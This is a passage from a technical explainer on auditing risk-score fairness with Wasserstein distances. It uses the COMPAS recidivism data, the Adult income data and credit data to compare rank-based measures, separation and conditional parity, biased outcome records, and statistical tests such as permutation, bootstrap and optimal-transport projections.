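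In the COMPAS table, the average gap over the scale is 18.2 percentage points. A vendor could change this gap by relabelling the ten scores, without changing any defendant's rank. The gap would fall to nearly 4.8 points if almost the whole length of the scale lay between the top two scores, and rise to nearly 24.5 if that length lay between the fourth and fifth.

Their remedy is to replace each score with its rank in the whole population before measuring the distance. If F is the CDF of everyone's scores and *f* is their density, the rank-standardised distance between groups with scores S_1 and S_2 is

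W_1(F(S_1), F(S_2)) = ∫ |F_1(*s*) − F_2(*s*)| *f*(*s*) d*s*

The right-hand side is the average selection-rate gap, with each cutoff weighted by the number of people who score there. When there are no ties and the CDFs don't cross, this average equals the probability that a random member of the higher-scoring group scores higher than a random member of the other group, minus one half.

Franks and Miroshnikov show that the two sides of the formula generally differ when the score distribution has atoms, as it does when many people share a score. The two sides agree if a person's rank is defined as the share of people strictly below them. The COMPAS distance is 17.9 percentage points under that definition, but the left-hand side gives 15.7 with the usual CDF, which counts people at or below a score. The correct figure of 17.9 is close to the unweighted average of 18.2 because COMPAS defendants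 are spread over the whole scale.

Ranks also have a serious drawback, which is that the distance no longer shrinks to zero as the groups' scores come together. That shrinking was one of the main reasons for using W_1. If everyone in one group has a risk of 50 percent and everyone in an equally large group has a risk of 50.1 percent, the distance in probability is 0.001, but the rank distance is 0.5, the same as for groups at 1 and 99 percent.

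Whether raw scores or ranks are better depends on how the score is used. Raw scores are better when a premium, interest rate or other quantity rises in proportion to the score, provided the auditor uses the scale on which the two are proportional. Ranks are better when a decision-maker selects a fixed share of people, such as the riskiest fifth, or when an auditor compares tools that report on different scales. Franks and Miroshnikov, who both worked on the earlier framework, now accept the rank version for measuring bias in how people are ordered, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about which use should take priority.

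### A reversal on income data

The choice can change which disparity looks worse. Becker and colleagues trained models on the Adult data set, a standard benchmark with records of 32,561 people, to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They then compared men's and women's scores separately among people who really did earn more than that (the favourable-outcome class) and among those who did not. "Score units" below means the average gap over evenly spaced cutoffs, and "ranks" means the average weighted by population:

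| Model | High earners, score units | High earners, ranks | Others, score units | Others, ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.161 | 0.107 | 0.118 | 0.164 |
| Logistic regression without sex as an input | 0.104 | 0.069 | 0.098 | 0.121 |
| XGBoost | 0.087 | 0.057 | 0.101 | 0.143 |

For the first logistic regression, the gap in score units is larger among high earners (0.161) than among the others (0.118). The order reverses when the gap is measured in ranks, with 0.107 for high earners and 0.164 for the others. Women are at a disadvantage in all four comparisons, and none of the gaps is likely to be due to chance.

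Becker and colleagues attribute the difference to the skewed scores. High earners are a minority in the data, so most people get a low predicted probability, and using ranks puts most of the weight on low cutoffs. The gap between men and women who earned less is concentrated at those cutoffs. Among high earners, more of the gap lies at higher cutoffs, which count fully in score units but get less weight in ranks because few people score near them.

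A developer who wanted to fix the larger gap first would therefore start with high earners under one measure and with everyone else under the other. Removing sex from the inputs shrinks all four gaps but doesn't prevent this reversal. The reversal disappears only with XGBoost, a more flexible method that combines many decision trees. With XGBoost, both measures give a larger gap for people who earned less.

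## Comparing people with the same outcome or circumstances

Most of the distances discussed so far compare whole groups, so they include any difference in how often the groups reoffend or default. If a lender's younger borrowers default more often than its older ones, an accurate tool will give them higher risk scores, and many people would find that acceptable. For a calibrated score, we can calculate how much distance the difference in outcome rates alone makes unavoidable.

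### The base-rate floor

Suppose that scores are probabilities and the tool is calibrated in both groups, so the outcome rate at each score equals the score. A group's average score then equals its base rate. W_1 is never smaller than the difference between the two averages, so

W_1 ≥ |base rate of group 1 − base rate of group 2|

The bound holds even for a tool that is wrong at individual scores, as long as each group's average score matches its base rate.

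Take two groups in which everyone has a risk of either 20 or 60 percent. In group A, 80 percent of people have the lower risk, so the base rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 28 percent. In group B only 40 percent have the lower risk, and the base rate is 44 percent. The floor is therefore 0.16. All four scores below are calibrated in both groups:

| Each person's score | Group A | Group B | W_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
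| Their true risk | 0.2 (80%), 0.6 (20%) | 0.2 (40%), 0.6 (60%) | 0.16 |
| Their group's base rate | 0.28 (everyone) | 0.44 (everyone) | 0.16 |
| Their actual outcome | 0 (72%), 1 (28%) | 0 (56%), 1 (44%) | 0.16 |
| Base rate in A, true risk in B | 0.28 (everyone) | 0.2 (40%), 0.6 (60%) | 0.224 |

W_1 for the last score exceeds the floor because turning A's distribution into B's lowers 40 percent of the scores by 0.08 and raises the other 60 percent by 0.32. These changes partly cancel in the averages but not in W_1. The excess arises here because the tool has detailed information about one group and none about the other, but it can also arise when true risks are more spread out in one group. In the extreme case of Blue College, the two schools had the same admission rate, so the floor was zero, but W_1 was 0.375.

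A distance at the floor does not show that a tool is good. The second score in the table reaches the floor because it is the same for everyone in a group, while the third reaches it by predicting perfectly. Becker and colleagues make a similar point about calibration, which a tool can satisfy while giving a group's high-risk and low-risk members the same intermediate score.

The floor varies widely between data sets. Medina-Olivares and colleagues list default rates for borrowers aged 25 or under and for older borrowers in eight public credit data sets. In one, 48.9 percent of the younger borrowers and 24.5 percent of the older ones defaulted, so W_1 for a calibrated probability score is at least 0.244. In another, the rates were 5.84 and 3.55 percent, so the floor is only about 0.023. A regulator who set a single limit of 0.05 would rule out every calibrated model on the first data set.

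The floor applies to COMPAS deciles only after they are converted to rearrest rates, because deciles are not probabilities. That conversion gave a distance of 13.2 percentage points, which reflects the surplus of reoffenders in ProPublica's files. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* corrects the two-year rearrest rate for all defendants from 45.1 percent to 36.2 percent. If the error inflated both groups' rates in the same proportion, the floor would fall to about 10.6 points. The correction barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so comparisons of people with the same outcome are more reliable on this data.

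### Distances for separation

To measure departures from separation, an auditor computes W_1 twice, once among people without the outcome and once among people with it. For whole-number scores where higher means riskier:

W_1 among non-reoffenders = Σ_c |FPR_1(*c*) − FPR_2(*c*)|

W_1 among reoffenders = Σ_c |FNR_1(*c*) − FNR_2(*c*)|

FPR_1(*c*) is group 1's false positive rate at cutoff *c*, the share of its non-reoffenders who score above *c*. FNR_1(*c*) is its false negative rate, the share of its reoffenders who score at or below *c*. Dividing each distance by the length of the scale gives the average error-rate gap over all cutoffs. Separation, also called equalised odds, holds when both distances are zero. Equal opportunity requires the distance to be zero only in the class with the favourable outcome, such as borrowers who repaid.

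Labels such as "true positive" can mislead when the score scale is reversed. Becker and colleagues reverse the COMPAS scale so that high scores are good, and they treat not reoffending as the positive outcome. Their "true positive" gap is therefore a gap among people who did not reoffend, and it matches ProPublica's false positive gap.

Becker and colleagues applied these measures to ProPublica's file of 7,214 defendants, comparing Black and white defendants. They converted scores to ranks and tested each result by shuffling the group labels 1,000 times:

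| What they compared | Average gap | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of non-reoffenders | 0.161 | below 0.01 |
| Scores of reoffenders | 0.154 | below 0.01 |
| Reoffending rates at the same score | 0.034 | 0.30 |
| ROC curves within each group | 0.016 | 0.31 |
| ROC curves across groups | 0.273 | below 0.01 |

The first two rows support ProPublica. If a randomly chosen defendant's score is the cutoff, the expected gap is 16 percentage points in false positive rates and 15 points in false negative rates. Black defendants had higher scores at every cutoff in both comparisons. ProPublica's cutoff of 4 gives larger gaps of 21 and 20 points, according to the error rates in the notebook *fair test*.

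Without the conversion to ranks, the average gap is 0.152 (about 1.4 deciles) among non-reoffenders and 0.163 (about 1.5 deciles) among reoffenders. The gap is now larger among reoffenders, but the difference of about 0.01 is too small to conclude that either group has the larger gap.

The next two rows support Northpointe. Reoffending rates at the same score differed by 3.4 points on average, a gap that chance could easily produce, and most of that difference favoured Black defendants. This fits ProPublica's counts, in which Black defendants were rearrested slightly more often than white defendants in the same risk band.

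An ROC curve shows how well a score separates two sets of people. It plots the share of one set above a cutoff against the share of the other, at every cutoff. COMPAS separates reoffenders from non-reoffenders about equally well within each racial group, and the two groups' curves nearly coincide. In this sense, the scales are "equally accurate for blacks and whites", as Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* claims.

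The last row illustrates the disagreement using random pairs of one Black and one white defendant, only one of whom reoffended. A useful score should usually rate the non-reoffender as lower risk. COMPAS does so about 27 percentage points more often when the non-reoffender is white than when the non-reoffender is Black, counting ties as half.

Within-group ROC curves can't detect this problem, because adding three points to every score in one group would leave that group's curve unchanged. Becker and colleagues prove that if both separation distances are zero, both ROC gaps are zero too, but the reverse does not hold. In their logistic regression on the Adult income data, 98 percent of the within-group ROC gap favoured women, even though women scored lower than men at every cutoff, among both high earners and the rest.

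The paper describes the COMPAS score it analyses as a predictor of violent reoffending, but this is almost certainly a mistake. The paper links to ProPublica's file on general reoffending, and the example in its software documentation, fair-scoring's *Getting Started*, uses the columns `decile_score` and `two_year_recid`. These contain the general score and whether the defendant reoffended at all within two years. The results therefore concern the same score as the decile table.

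### What remains after conditioning on the outcome

Separation distances may seem to answer the objection that scores differ between groups because outcomes differ. In the smaller COMPAS data set, if Black defendants had the same base rate as white defendants but kept their own error rates, 53.7 percent of them would score above a cutoff of 4, instead of 57.6 percent. The gap with white defendants would shrink only from 24.5 to about 21 percentage points.

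Differences in risk could explain more than four points of the gap, because error rates also depend on how risk is distributed. In the example with risks of 20 and 60 percent, suppose everyone's score is their true risk. Among people without the outcome, 11 percent of group A and 43 percent of group B have the higher score. Among people with the outcome, the shares are 43 and 82 percent. The two separation distances are 0.127 and 0.156, almost as large as the whole-group distance of 0.16, even though every score is correct.

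This happens because people who do not reoffend did not all have the same chance of reoffending. Some were likely to reoffend but did not, and a group with more high-risk members has more such people. A positive separation distance shows that non-reoffenders in one group bear more of the harm from high scores, but not that the tool overstated their risk.

### Comparing people in similar circumstances

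An auditor can instead compare people who share a characteristic that the decision-maker may legitimately use, such as income. **Conditional demographic parity** holds when, at each level of that characteristic, score distributions are the same in all groups. Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, illustrate it with an invented lender:

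| Income | Share of men | Men approved | Share of women | Women approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 30% | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Low | 60% | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| All | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The lender approves half the men and half the women, so the whole-group distance between their outcomes is zero. At every income level, though, men's approval rate is 20 points higher. The overall rates match only because a larger share of the women have high incomes.

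Adding credit history to the example shows how much depends on the choice of characteristic. Suppose that at each income level 75 percent of men and 25 percent of women have a long credit history. Suppose also that the lender approves 90 percent of high-income applicants with a long history and 50 percent of those with a short one. At medium income the rates are 70 and 30 percent, and at low income 50 and 10 percent. These numbers reproduce every approval rate in the table above, but the gap now depends on whom the auditor compares:

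| Applicants compared | Gap in approval rates | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 points | Nobody |
| Same income | 20 points | Men |
| Same credit history | 20 points | Women |
| Same income and credit history | 0 points | Nobody |

Among applicants with a long credit history, the lender approves 60 percent of men and 80 percent of women, because the women have higher incomes. Although the last row controls for the most, it may not be the best comparison. If women have short histories because banks used to record joint loans in their husbands' names, controlling for credit history hides the effect of that practice. If an auditor conditioned on everything that goes into the score, any tool that applies one fixed formula to everyone and ignores group membership would pass, because people with identical inputs get identical scores.

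Ghassemi and colleagues propose two ways to combine the distances at different levels into one number. The simpler one is a weighted average. The auditor can weight all levels equally, weight each level by its population, or weight it by the average of the two groups' shares at that level so that the larger group doesn't dominate. Equal weights give a level with a handful of people as much influence as one with thousands. In the lender example, the average is 0.2 with any weights because the distance is the same at every income.

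The other measure transports the characteristic itself. The penalty for matching people at the same level is the distance between their groups' scores at that level, and the penalty for matching people at different levels is infinite. As defined, the measure is therefore infinite whenever the groups' income distributions differ. In the lender example, half the men would have to move to another income level to match the women's distribution. The algorithm that Ghassemi and colleagues use replaces infinity with a large finite penalty, but the result then partly reflects the difference in incomes, which the lender didn't cause, so the weighted average is the better choice for an audit.

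Their experiments test the measures as penalties during training, on two classification and two regression data sets. Models trained with the new penalties generally achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and conditional parity than earlier methods. On all four data sets, the penalty based on equal weights was among the best under the equal-weights measure, and the transport penalty was among the best under the transport measure. Part of the advantage therefore comes from evaluating models with the same measure used to train them. A model that used only the permitted characteristic fully satisfied conditional parity but was much less accurate.

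### Changing the criterion in training

Medina-Olivares and colleagues built *findr* so that a lender can switch criteria without changing the rest of the model. It combines a logistic regression with a neural network and minimizes

prediction error + λ × fairness penalty

where λ sets how much weight the penalty gets. For independence, the penalty is W_1 between whole groups. For equal opportunity, it is W_1 among people who repaid, and for equalised odds, it is the sum of the distances among people who repaid and people who defaulted.

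Switching criteria also changes the effect of a given λ. In the example with risks of 20 and 60 percent, the penalties for the same accurate scores are 0.16 for independence, 0.127 for equal opportunity and 0.283 for equalised odds. A lender who switches from independence to equalised odds without changing λ therefore starts with a penalty nearly twice as large. Comparing models at the same remaining distance avoids part of this problem, though a distance of 0.05 still means something different under each criterion.

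The published results cover only equalised odds. Medina-Olivares and colleagues report that the other criteria led to broadly the same comparisons between findr, plain logistic regression and a neural network. This is evidence about which model does best, but it doesn't show whether one criterion reduces accuracy more than another.

The cost under equalised odds varied a great deal between data sets. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a random defaulter gets a higher risk score than a random non-defaulter, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss:

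| Data set | Difference in default rates by age | AUC, λ = 0 | AUC, λ = 0.1 | AUC, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan Credit Default | 5.2 points | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.665 |
| Vehicle Car Loan | 3.0 points | 0.641 | 0.611 | 0.513 |

On the Taiwan data a light penalty did not reduce predictive power, while on the vehicle loans a heavy one left findr with almost none. The difference in base rates does not explain the pattern, because AUC stayed fairly stable as λ rose on the South German data, where the groups' default rates differ by 15 points. Under any of the three criteria, a model can bring the penalty to zero by giving everyone the same score, so auditors who see a small distance should check that the score still has predictive power.

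Reducing one disparity can also increase another. When Becker and colleagues removed sex from their German credit model, the average gap between men and women among bad risks fell from 0.092 to 0.025, while the calibration gap rose from 0.291 to 0.299. The test sample was too small to distinguish either change from noise, but their advice to track several measures after any correction is sensible.

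### When the recorded outcome is biased

Comparing people with the same outcome assumes that the records show what people did. The COMPAS data record arrests, which also depend on how police act. If police treat the groups differently, conditioning on arrests can hide a disparity.

Suppose that 40 of 100 people in each of two groups commit a new offence, and police arrest them all. In group B, police also arrest 20 people who have committed no offence. A tool then predicts arrests perfectly and gives a high score to exactly the people whom police will arrest:

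| People compared | High scores in group A | High scores in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40% | 60% |
| Arrested | 100% | 100% |
| Not arrested | 0% | 0% |
| Committed an offence | 100% | 100% |
| Committed no offence | 0% | 33% |

Both separation distances are zero when the auditor uses arrests, but a third of the innocent people in group B have high scores, compared with none in group A. Calibration doesn't reveal the problem either, because everyone in both groups with a high score is arrested.

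Biased records can also make a fair tool look unfair. If a tool gave high scores only to the 40 people in each group who really offended, it would appear to miss a third of the arrests in group B and none in group A. Correcting this apparent leniency would raise the scores of innocent people in group B.

The whole-group comparison does show the disparity in the table, as a gap of 20 points, which is a good reason to report it even when outcomes differ. But the gap would be the same if 20 more people in group B had really offended, so the scores and arrest records cannot show which explanation is right. Deciding between them requires outside evidence, such as surveys that ask people about crimes they have suffered or committed.

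An auditor can calculate how biased policing would have to be to explain the whole gap in base rates. Suppose that Black and white defendants in Broward County reoffended equally often and that police arrested only people who had reoffended. Police would then have had to arrest Black reoffenders 1.34 times as often as white reoffenders to produce base rates of 52.3 and 39.1 percent. A smaller difference in policing would explain part of the gap, and an auditor could estimate how much from evidence on arrests for comparable conduct.

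Conditional demographic parity has the same weakness when the permitted characteristic comes from biased records. If a score depends only on the number of prior arrests, the groups' score distributions match exactly among people with the same number, whatever the reasons for those arrests. Recording a loan default involves less discretion than making an arrest, but lenders observe defaults only for people who got a loan. If a lender wrongly turned down many applicants from one group, its records don't show that those applicants would have repaid.

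## Sampling error and statistical tests

The distance of 1.64 deciles between Black and white defendants' scores is exact for the 5,278 people scored in Broward County. It is only an estimate of the distance for defendants in general, because another year's defendants would have given a slightly different number. Such estimates tend to be too high when groups are similar, because the distance between two samples is almost always above zero even if they come from the same distribution.

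### Why the distance is almost never zero

W_1 is zero only if both samples have exactly the same share of people at every score. Random sampling rarely produces such a match, and with groups of 3,175 and 2,103 people it can't unless everyone has the same score, because no share other than 0 or 1 is possible in both groups. Chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out, because W_1 adds up the absolute gap at each cutoff.

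The size of this chance distance is easy to approximate. Suppose that both groups' scores come from one distribution with CDF F, and that the samples contain *n* and *m* people. At a cutoff *c*, the gap between the two sample CDFs averages zero and has a variance of F(*c*)(1 − F(*c*))(1/*n* + 1/*m*). The gap is approximately normal, and the average size of a normal variable centred on zero is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. Adding up the cutoffs gives

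expected W_1 ≈ Σ_c 0.80 × √(F(*c*)(1 − F(*c*))(1/*n* + 1/*m*))

Gaps at neighbouring cutoffs are correlated, but this doesn't affect the average of their sum. Since F is unknown, the auditor estimates it with the CDF of the pooled samples. For Black and white defendants, the formula reduces to about 2.98 × √(1/*n* + 1/*m*), which gives 0.08 deciles at the full group sizes and 0.60 deciles with 50 people in each group. Halving the chance distance requires four times as many people in each group.

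Subtracting 0.08 from 1.64 would be a mistake because the formula applies only when the groups have the same distribution. Where the two CDFs are clearly apart, as they are at all nine COMPAS cutoffs, sampling error is as likely to shrink a gap as to widen it, so it does not bias the distance upward.

W_2 has a larger bias than W_1 on a ten-point scale. When two large samples come from the same distribution, the monotone coupling moves a few people by one point and nobody further. Squaring a one-point move doesn't change it, so W_2² equals W_1, and W_2 is larger than W_1 because W_1 is below one. At the full COMPAS group sizes, W_2 is nearly 0.3 deciles by chance alone, and halving that would take sixteen times as many people.

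### Small and intersectional groups

ProPublica's file of 6,172 defendants also contains some much smaller groups. Comparing each with the 2,103 white defendants gives these chance distances:

| Group compared with white defendants | People | Expected W_1 if the distributions were identical |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 509 | 0.13 |
| Asian | 31 | 0.49 |
| Native American | 11 | 0.82 |

The last figure is rough because the normal approximation is poor for 11 people, but an auditor who ranks groups by their distance from white defendants will still tend to rank the smallest groups highest, however the tool scores them. Combining categories such as race, sex and age band makes the problem worse, since each split makes the groups smaller. A rule that flags any distance above 0.5 deciles would flag two groups of 50 about half the time even if their scores came from the same distribution.

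Splitting also multiplies the number of comparisons. According to Responsibly, none of the 11 Native American defendants scored 1, although 28.8 percent of white defendants did. If the tool scored both groups alike, that would happen about 2 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the auditor could have picked out many other groups and scores. Among 20 independent comparisons with no real difference, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5 percent level is 64 percent. A simple and cautious remedy is to divide the 5 percent threshold by the number of comparisons.

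### The permutation test

Instead of relying on a formula, an auditor can measure the chance distance directly by shuffling the group labels:

1. Compute W_1 between the two real groups.
2. Pool everyone's scores and deal the group labels out again at random, keeping the group sizes the same.
3. Compute W_1 between the shuffled groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999.
5. Count the shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one. Add one to this count and to the number of shuffles, then divide the first by the second to get the *p*-value.

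If group membership is unrelated to the scores, the real labels are equivalent to one more random shuffle. The distance they produce is then no more likely than any other to be among the largest 5 percent, so the test raises a false alarm at most 5 percent of the time at any sample size. Distances from shuffled labels have the same upward bias as the real one, so the bias needs no correction. The test also remains valid when scores are tied.

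On the COMPAS table, shuffled distances would average 0.08, and none would come near the observed 1.64. The *p*-value from 999 shuffles would be 0.001, the lowest possible with that number of shuffles. For Hispanic and white defendants, W_1 is 0.28, about twice the value expected by chance, and a normal approximation to the shuffled distances gives a *p*-value of about 0.03.

A permutation test can't make up for a lack of data. Suppose one group of three people scores 1, 1 and 2 and another scores 2, 3 and 3, so that W_1 is 4/3. There are 20 ways to assign the group labels, and four of them give a distance of 4/3. The *p*-value is therefore 0.2, even though 4/3 is the largest distance possible with these six scores.

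The auditor must shuffle group labels in a way that matches the fairness criterion. To test separation, the auditor should shuffle labels only among people with the same outcome. To test conditional demographic parity, the auditor should shuffle them within each income level, or within each level of whatever characteristic the comparison holds fixed. If some people appear in the data several times, each person's records should all receive the same label in a shuffle, because they are not independent evidence.

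### Bootstrap intervals

A permutation test shows whether a distance could be due to chance, but it doesn't give a range of plausible values for the distance. For that, auditors often use the bootstrap. They draw *n* people from the first group with replacement, so that some may appear more than once and others not at all, and *m* people from the second group in the same way. They compute W_1 between the two resamples, repeat the resampling and calculation a few thousand times, and report the range of the middle 95 percent of the results.

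This works well for Black and white defendants because the white CDF is higher at every cutoff, by far more than sampling error, so W_1 behaves like a difference between two averages. Its standard error is 0.075 deciles, and a bootstrap interval would be close to the usual normal interval of 1.49 to 1.79 deciles. Dividing by the nine cutoffs gives an average selection-rate gap of 16.6 to 19.9 percentage points.

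The method fails when the groups are alike. Resampled distances are almost never zero, so the interval nearly always excludes zero, even when the true distance is zero. The interval is also too high, because each resample adds new random gaps to those already in the data. These two sources of error are independent and equal in size, so the typical gap grows by a factor of √2. Two identically scored groups of 50 would have an average sample distance of about 0.60, and their resampled distances would average about 0.84.

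Drawing far fewer people in each resample and rescaling the results corrects the bootstrap in theory, but the auditor must then choose how many to draw. The permutation test is simpler and more reliable for testing whether the groups' scores differ at all.

### Limit theorems

The same split between groups that differ and groups that don't runs through the theory. For powers *p* above 1, del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2018), in *A Central Limit Theorem for L_p transportation cost with applications to Fairness*, proved that the sample value of W_p^*p* is approximately normal around its own average in large samples. With extra smoothness conditions, they could replace that average by the true W_p^*p*, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval:

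sample W_p^*p* ± 1.96 × σ̂ × √(1/*n* + 1/*m*)

The estimate σ̂ is computed from the two sorted samples. The theorem requires continuous quantile functions, which means that neither group's range of scores can have a gap. The theorem suits a lender's finely graded default probabilities but does not cover COMPAS deciles, whose quantile functions jump from one whole number to the next.

For scores with finitely many values, del Barrio and colleagues refer to a theorem by Sommerfeld and Munk, whose limit need not be normal. The reason is easy to see for W_1 on deciles. Let G_c be the normal sampling error of the gap at cutoff *c*, rescaled for sample size. The error in W_1 then approaches

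Σ ±G_c (over cutoffs where the true CDFs differ) + Σ |G_c| (over cutoffs where they are equal)

The sign in the first sum depends on which group's CDF is higher. If the CDFs differ at every cutoff, only this sum remains and the limit is normal. If the groups have identical distributions, only the second sum remains, which is never negative and has an average equal to the chance distance calculated above. If the CDFs differ at some cutoffs and coincide at others, the limit includes both sums, and a standard bootstrap interval is unreliable.

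With *p* above 1, the normal limit breaks down at zero distance for another reason. Two normal distributions with the same variance and means μ apart have W_2² = μ². If sampling error changes the estimated difference in means to μ + *e*, the squared distance changes by 2μ*e* + *e*². The first term dominates and is roughly normal when μ is well above zero, but when μ is zero only *e*² remains, which is much smaller and never negative. In this example, del Barrio and colleagues' σ for W_2² is 2|μ|, which is zero when the two distributions are identical, so their interval does not apply in that case.

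### Several features at once

Comparing several features makes sampling error shrink much more slowly as the samples grow. If two samples of *n* people are drawn from the same uniform distribution over *d* features, with *d* at least 3, the Wasserstein distance between them shrinks roughly in proportion to *n*^(−1/*d*). Halving that distance takes eight times as many people with three features and 1,024 times as many with ten. With more features, people are further from their nearest counterparts in the other sample, even when the populations are identical.

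Three ten-point scores have only 1,000 possible combinations, so with a large enough sample, sampling error would shrink at the faster rate that applies to a single score. But most audits have too few people to fill those combinations. A permutation test is still valid for any number of scores, though it may detect only large differences.

### Statistical significance and size

A small *p*-value is evidence that the true distance is not exactly zero, but in a large data set even a very small distance can produce one. With a million people in each group, sampling error alone would produce a distance of about 0.004 deciles on the COMPAS scale. A measured W_1 of 0.02 would then be highly significant, even though it corresponds to an average selection-rate gap of only 0.2 percentage points. With 50 people per group, a test could easily miss a true distance large enough to affect many decisions.

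Del Barrio and colleagues reverse the usual question. The auditor first picks a distance Δ₀ that would be large enough to matter, and the null hypothesis is that the true distance is at least Δ₀. Rejecting it is evidence that the groups are close, which a failure to find a difference is not. The test rejects at the 5 percent level when

sample W_p^*p* < Δ₀^*p* − 1.645 × σ̂ × √(1/*n* + 1/*m*)

In simulations using bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and Δ₀ = 1, with *p* = 2 and samples of 50, the test wrongly declared the groups close in 7.4 percent of runs when the true distance was exactly 1, a little above the intended 5 percent. When the true distance was 0.9, the test correctly declared them close in 17 percent of runs with samples of 50 and in 94 percent with samples of 2,000. Small groups therefore make it hard to show whether a tool treats people differently.

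An audit should report both a test of whether the distance is zero and an upper bound on it, as the results for Hispanic and white defendants show. Their distance of 0.28 deciles is probably not zero, given a *p*-value of about 0.03, and is probably below half a decile, since the upper end of a one-sided 95 percent interval is just under 0.5. The part that favours white defendants, 0.012 deciles at the cutoffs of 8 and 9, is well within sampling error.

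The auditor has to base Δ₀ on the decisions made with the scores, because statistics cannot supply it. Del Barrio and colleagues illustrate one way to do this, using a logistic regression that predicts high incomes in the Adult data. They gradually moved the model's inputs for men and women, such as age and education, towards a common distribution and recalculated the scores. The ratio of selection rates reached 0.8, the four-fifths standard, once W_2² between the two groups' scores fell below 0.00225, which is a W_2 of about 0.047 on the probability scale. This threshold is specific to one model and one data set, but an auditor who can run another tool on altered inputs could repeat the exercise. The auditor should set Δ₀ before seeing the result, to avoid the temptation to choose a limit that the tool happens to meet.

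### Distance to the nearest fair distribution

Another family of tests uses optimal transport to measure how far the sample would have to move before the model counted as fair, rather than how far apart two groups' scores are. The moves change people's features, such as age or number of prior arrests. Changing someone's group or recorded outcome counts as an infinite distance, so those stay fixed. If the model is fair in the population, the sample should be close to a distribution under which the model is fair.

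Taskesen, Blanchet and colleagues (2020), in *A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness*, developed a test based on Wasserstein distance for logistic regression. The null hypothesis is that, among people with the positive outcome, the average predicted probability is the same in both groups. The test statistic is *N* × W_2², where *N* is the sample size and W_2 is the Wasserstein distance from the sample to the nearest distribution that satisfies this condition. If the null hypothesis is true, the statistic's distribution approaches that of a constant times a squared standard normal variable (chi-squared with one degree of freedom) as *N* grows. In simulations with a fair model, the test was set to a false alarm rate of 5 percent, but the actual rate was 0.7 percent with 100 people and about 4 percent with 500 or 1,000.

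Taskesen and colleagues then trained models on ProPublica's COMPAS data, with penalties of different strengths that pull the coefficients towards zero. The test rejected fairness for most of these models and accepted it only under a strong penalty, which reduced accuracy. That acceptance is weak evidence of fairness, because shrinking the coefficients moves everyone's predicted probability towards one half, which makes the group averages converge. With a cutoff of one half, shrinking all the coefficients in proportion doesn't change any decisions.

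*Testing Group Fairness via Optimal Transport Projections* (Si, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) tests the decisions themselves. For equal opportunity, the null hypothesis is that the two groups have the same true positive rate. The statistic is the sample size *N* times the smallest average change in people's features that would equalise the rates in the sample. Only people near the decision boundary need their features changed, since a small change flips their classification. A program can therefore sort people by how much flipping their classification narrows the gap per unit of change, and flip them in that order until the gap closes.

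On 1,000 random splits of the COMPAS data, the test rejected an ordinary support vector machine (a standard classifier) every time and a version trained for fairness in 16.6 percent of splits. The test should reject an exactly fair model about 5 percent of the time, so the 16.6 percent rate suggests a large improvement but not exact fairness. The splits reuse the same defendants, so their results are not independent. Welch's *t*-test, a standard comparison of two averages, gave nearly the same rates of 100 and 16.1 percent. For a single condition, the newer method therefore adds little beyond showing which people would have to change. It is more useful for equalised odds, where it tests two conditions at once.

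Exact fairness is a strict null hypothesis, and Si and colleagues also offer a version that tolerates a small gap. *Testing Fairness with Utility Trade-offs* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also requires the model to be useful. Its null hypothesis is that the average gap over all cutoffs is at most ε and the expected benefit of the decisions is at least *r*. The statistic is again *N* times the squared W_2 distance to the nearest distribution that meets both conditions. On the COMPAS data and two other data sets, stronger penalties on the model made rejection less likely but reduced accuracy.

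A rejection from this test doesn't show that a model is unfair, because the model may have failed on usefulness. In a simulated pricing problem, the statistic rose as Chen and colleagues raised *r* from 1.2 to 2.8, although no customer could yield a benefit above 2.0. As written, the fairness condition applies each group's decision rule to the same population and compares the results. A model that ignores group membership has only one rule, so it always meets this condition, even if differences in features put the two groups' actual scores far apart.

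All three papers test new models trained on COMPAS data, so their results are not direct evidence about Northpointe's tool. An outside auditor couldn't easily run these tests on that tool, because the auditor would need to know how the score responds to changes in a person's features, and Northpointe keeps its formula secret. The result also depends on how the auditor measures distance between features, for instance how many years' difference in age counts as much as one prior arrest. Taskesen and colleagues warn against adjusting that choice to get a favourable result.

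### Certifying fairness when the population changes

Each of these tests assumes that the people in the sample resemble those whom the tool will score later. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, drop that assumption. They consider all populations within a Wasserstein distance δ of the sample, a set called a Wasserstein ball, and find the largest gap between groups that a fixed yes-or-no model could produce in any of them. If that gap is at most ε, they certify the model as fair to within ε.

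The algorithm finds the worst case by moving people across the decision boundary in whichever direction widens the gap, starting with the moves that widen it most per unit of distance. Suppose there are 50 people in each of two groups and the average move may be at most 0.01, which allows 1 unit of movement in total. If five people in one group are 0.1 below the boundary and five in the other are 0.1 above it, moving all ten across uses the full unit and can widen the gap by 20 percentage points. A model with many people near its boundary is therefore hard to certify.

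Small groups are also hard to certify. Ehyaei and colleagues prove a bound for the case where nobody may move further than δ. The worst gap is at most the current gap plus the share of all people within δ of the boundary, divided by the smaller group's share of the population. If 1 percent of people are that close, the bound is 2 percentage points above the current gap when the groups are equally large and 20 points above it when the smaller group makes up 5 percent of the population.

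In the main experiment, Ehyaei and colleagues drew 1,000 home equity credit applications, trained a support vector machine on them, and computed the gap in that sample, the worst-case gap within δ = 0.01, and the gap in the full data set. They repeated this 10,000 times. The sample gap varied widely, while the worst-case gap usually exceeded the gap in the full data set, as a certificate is meant to.

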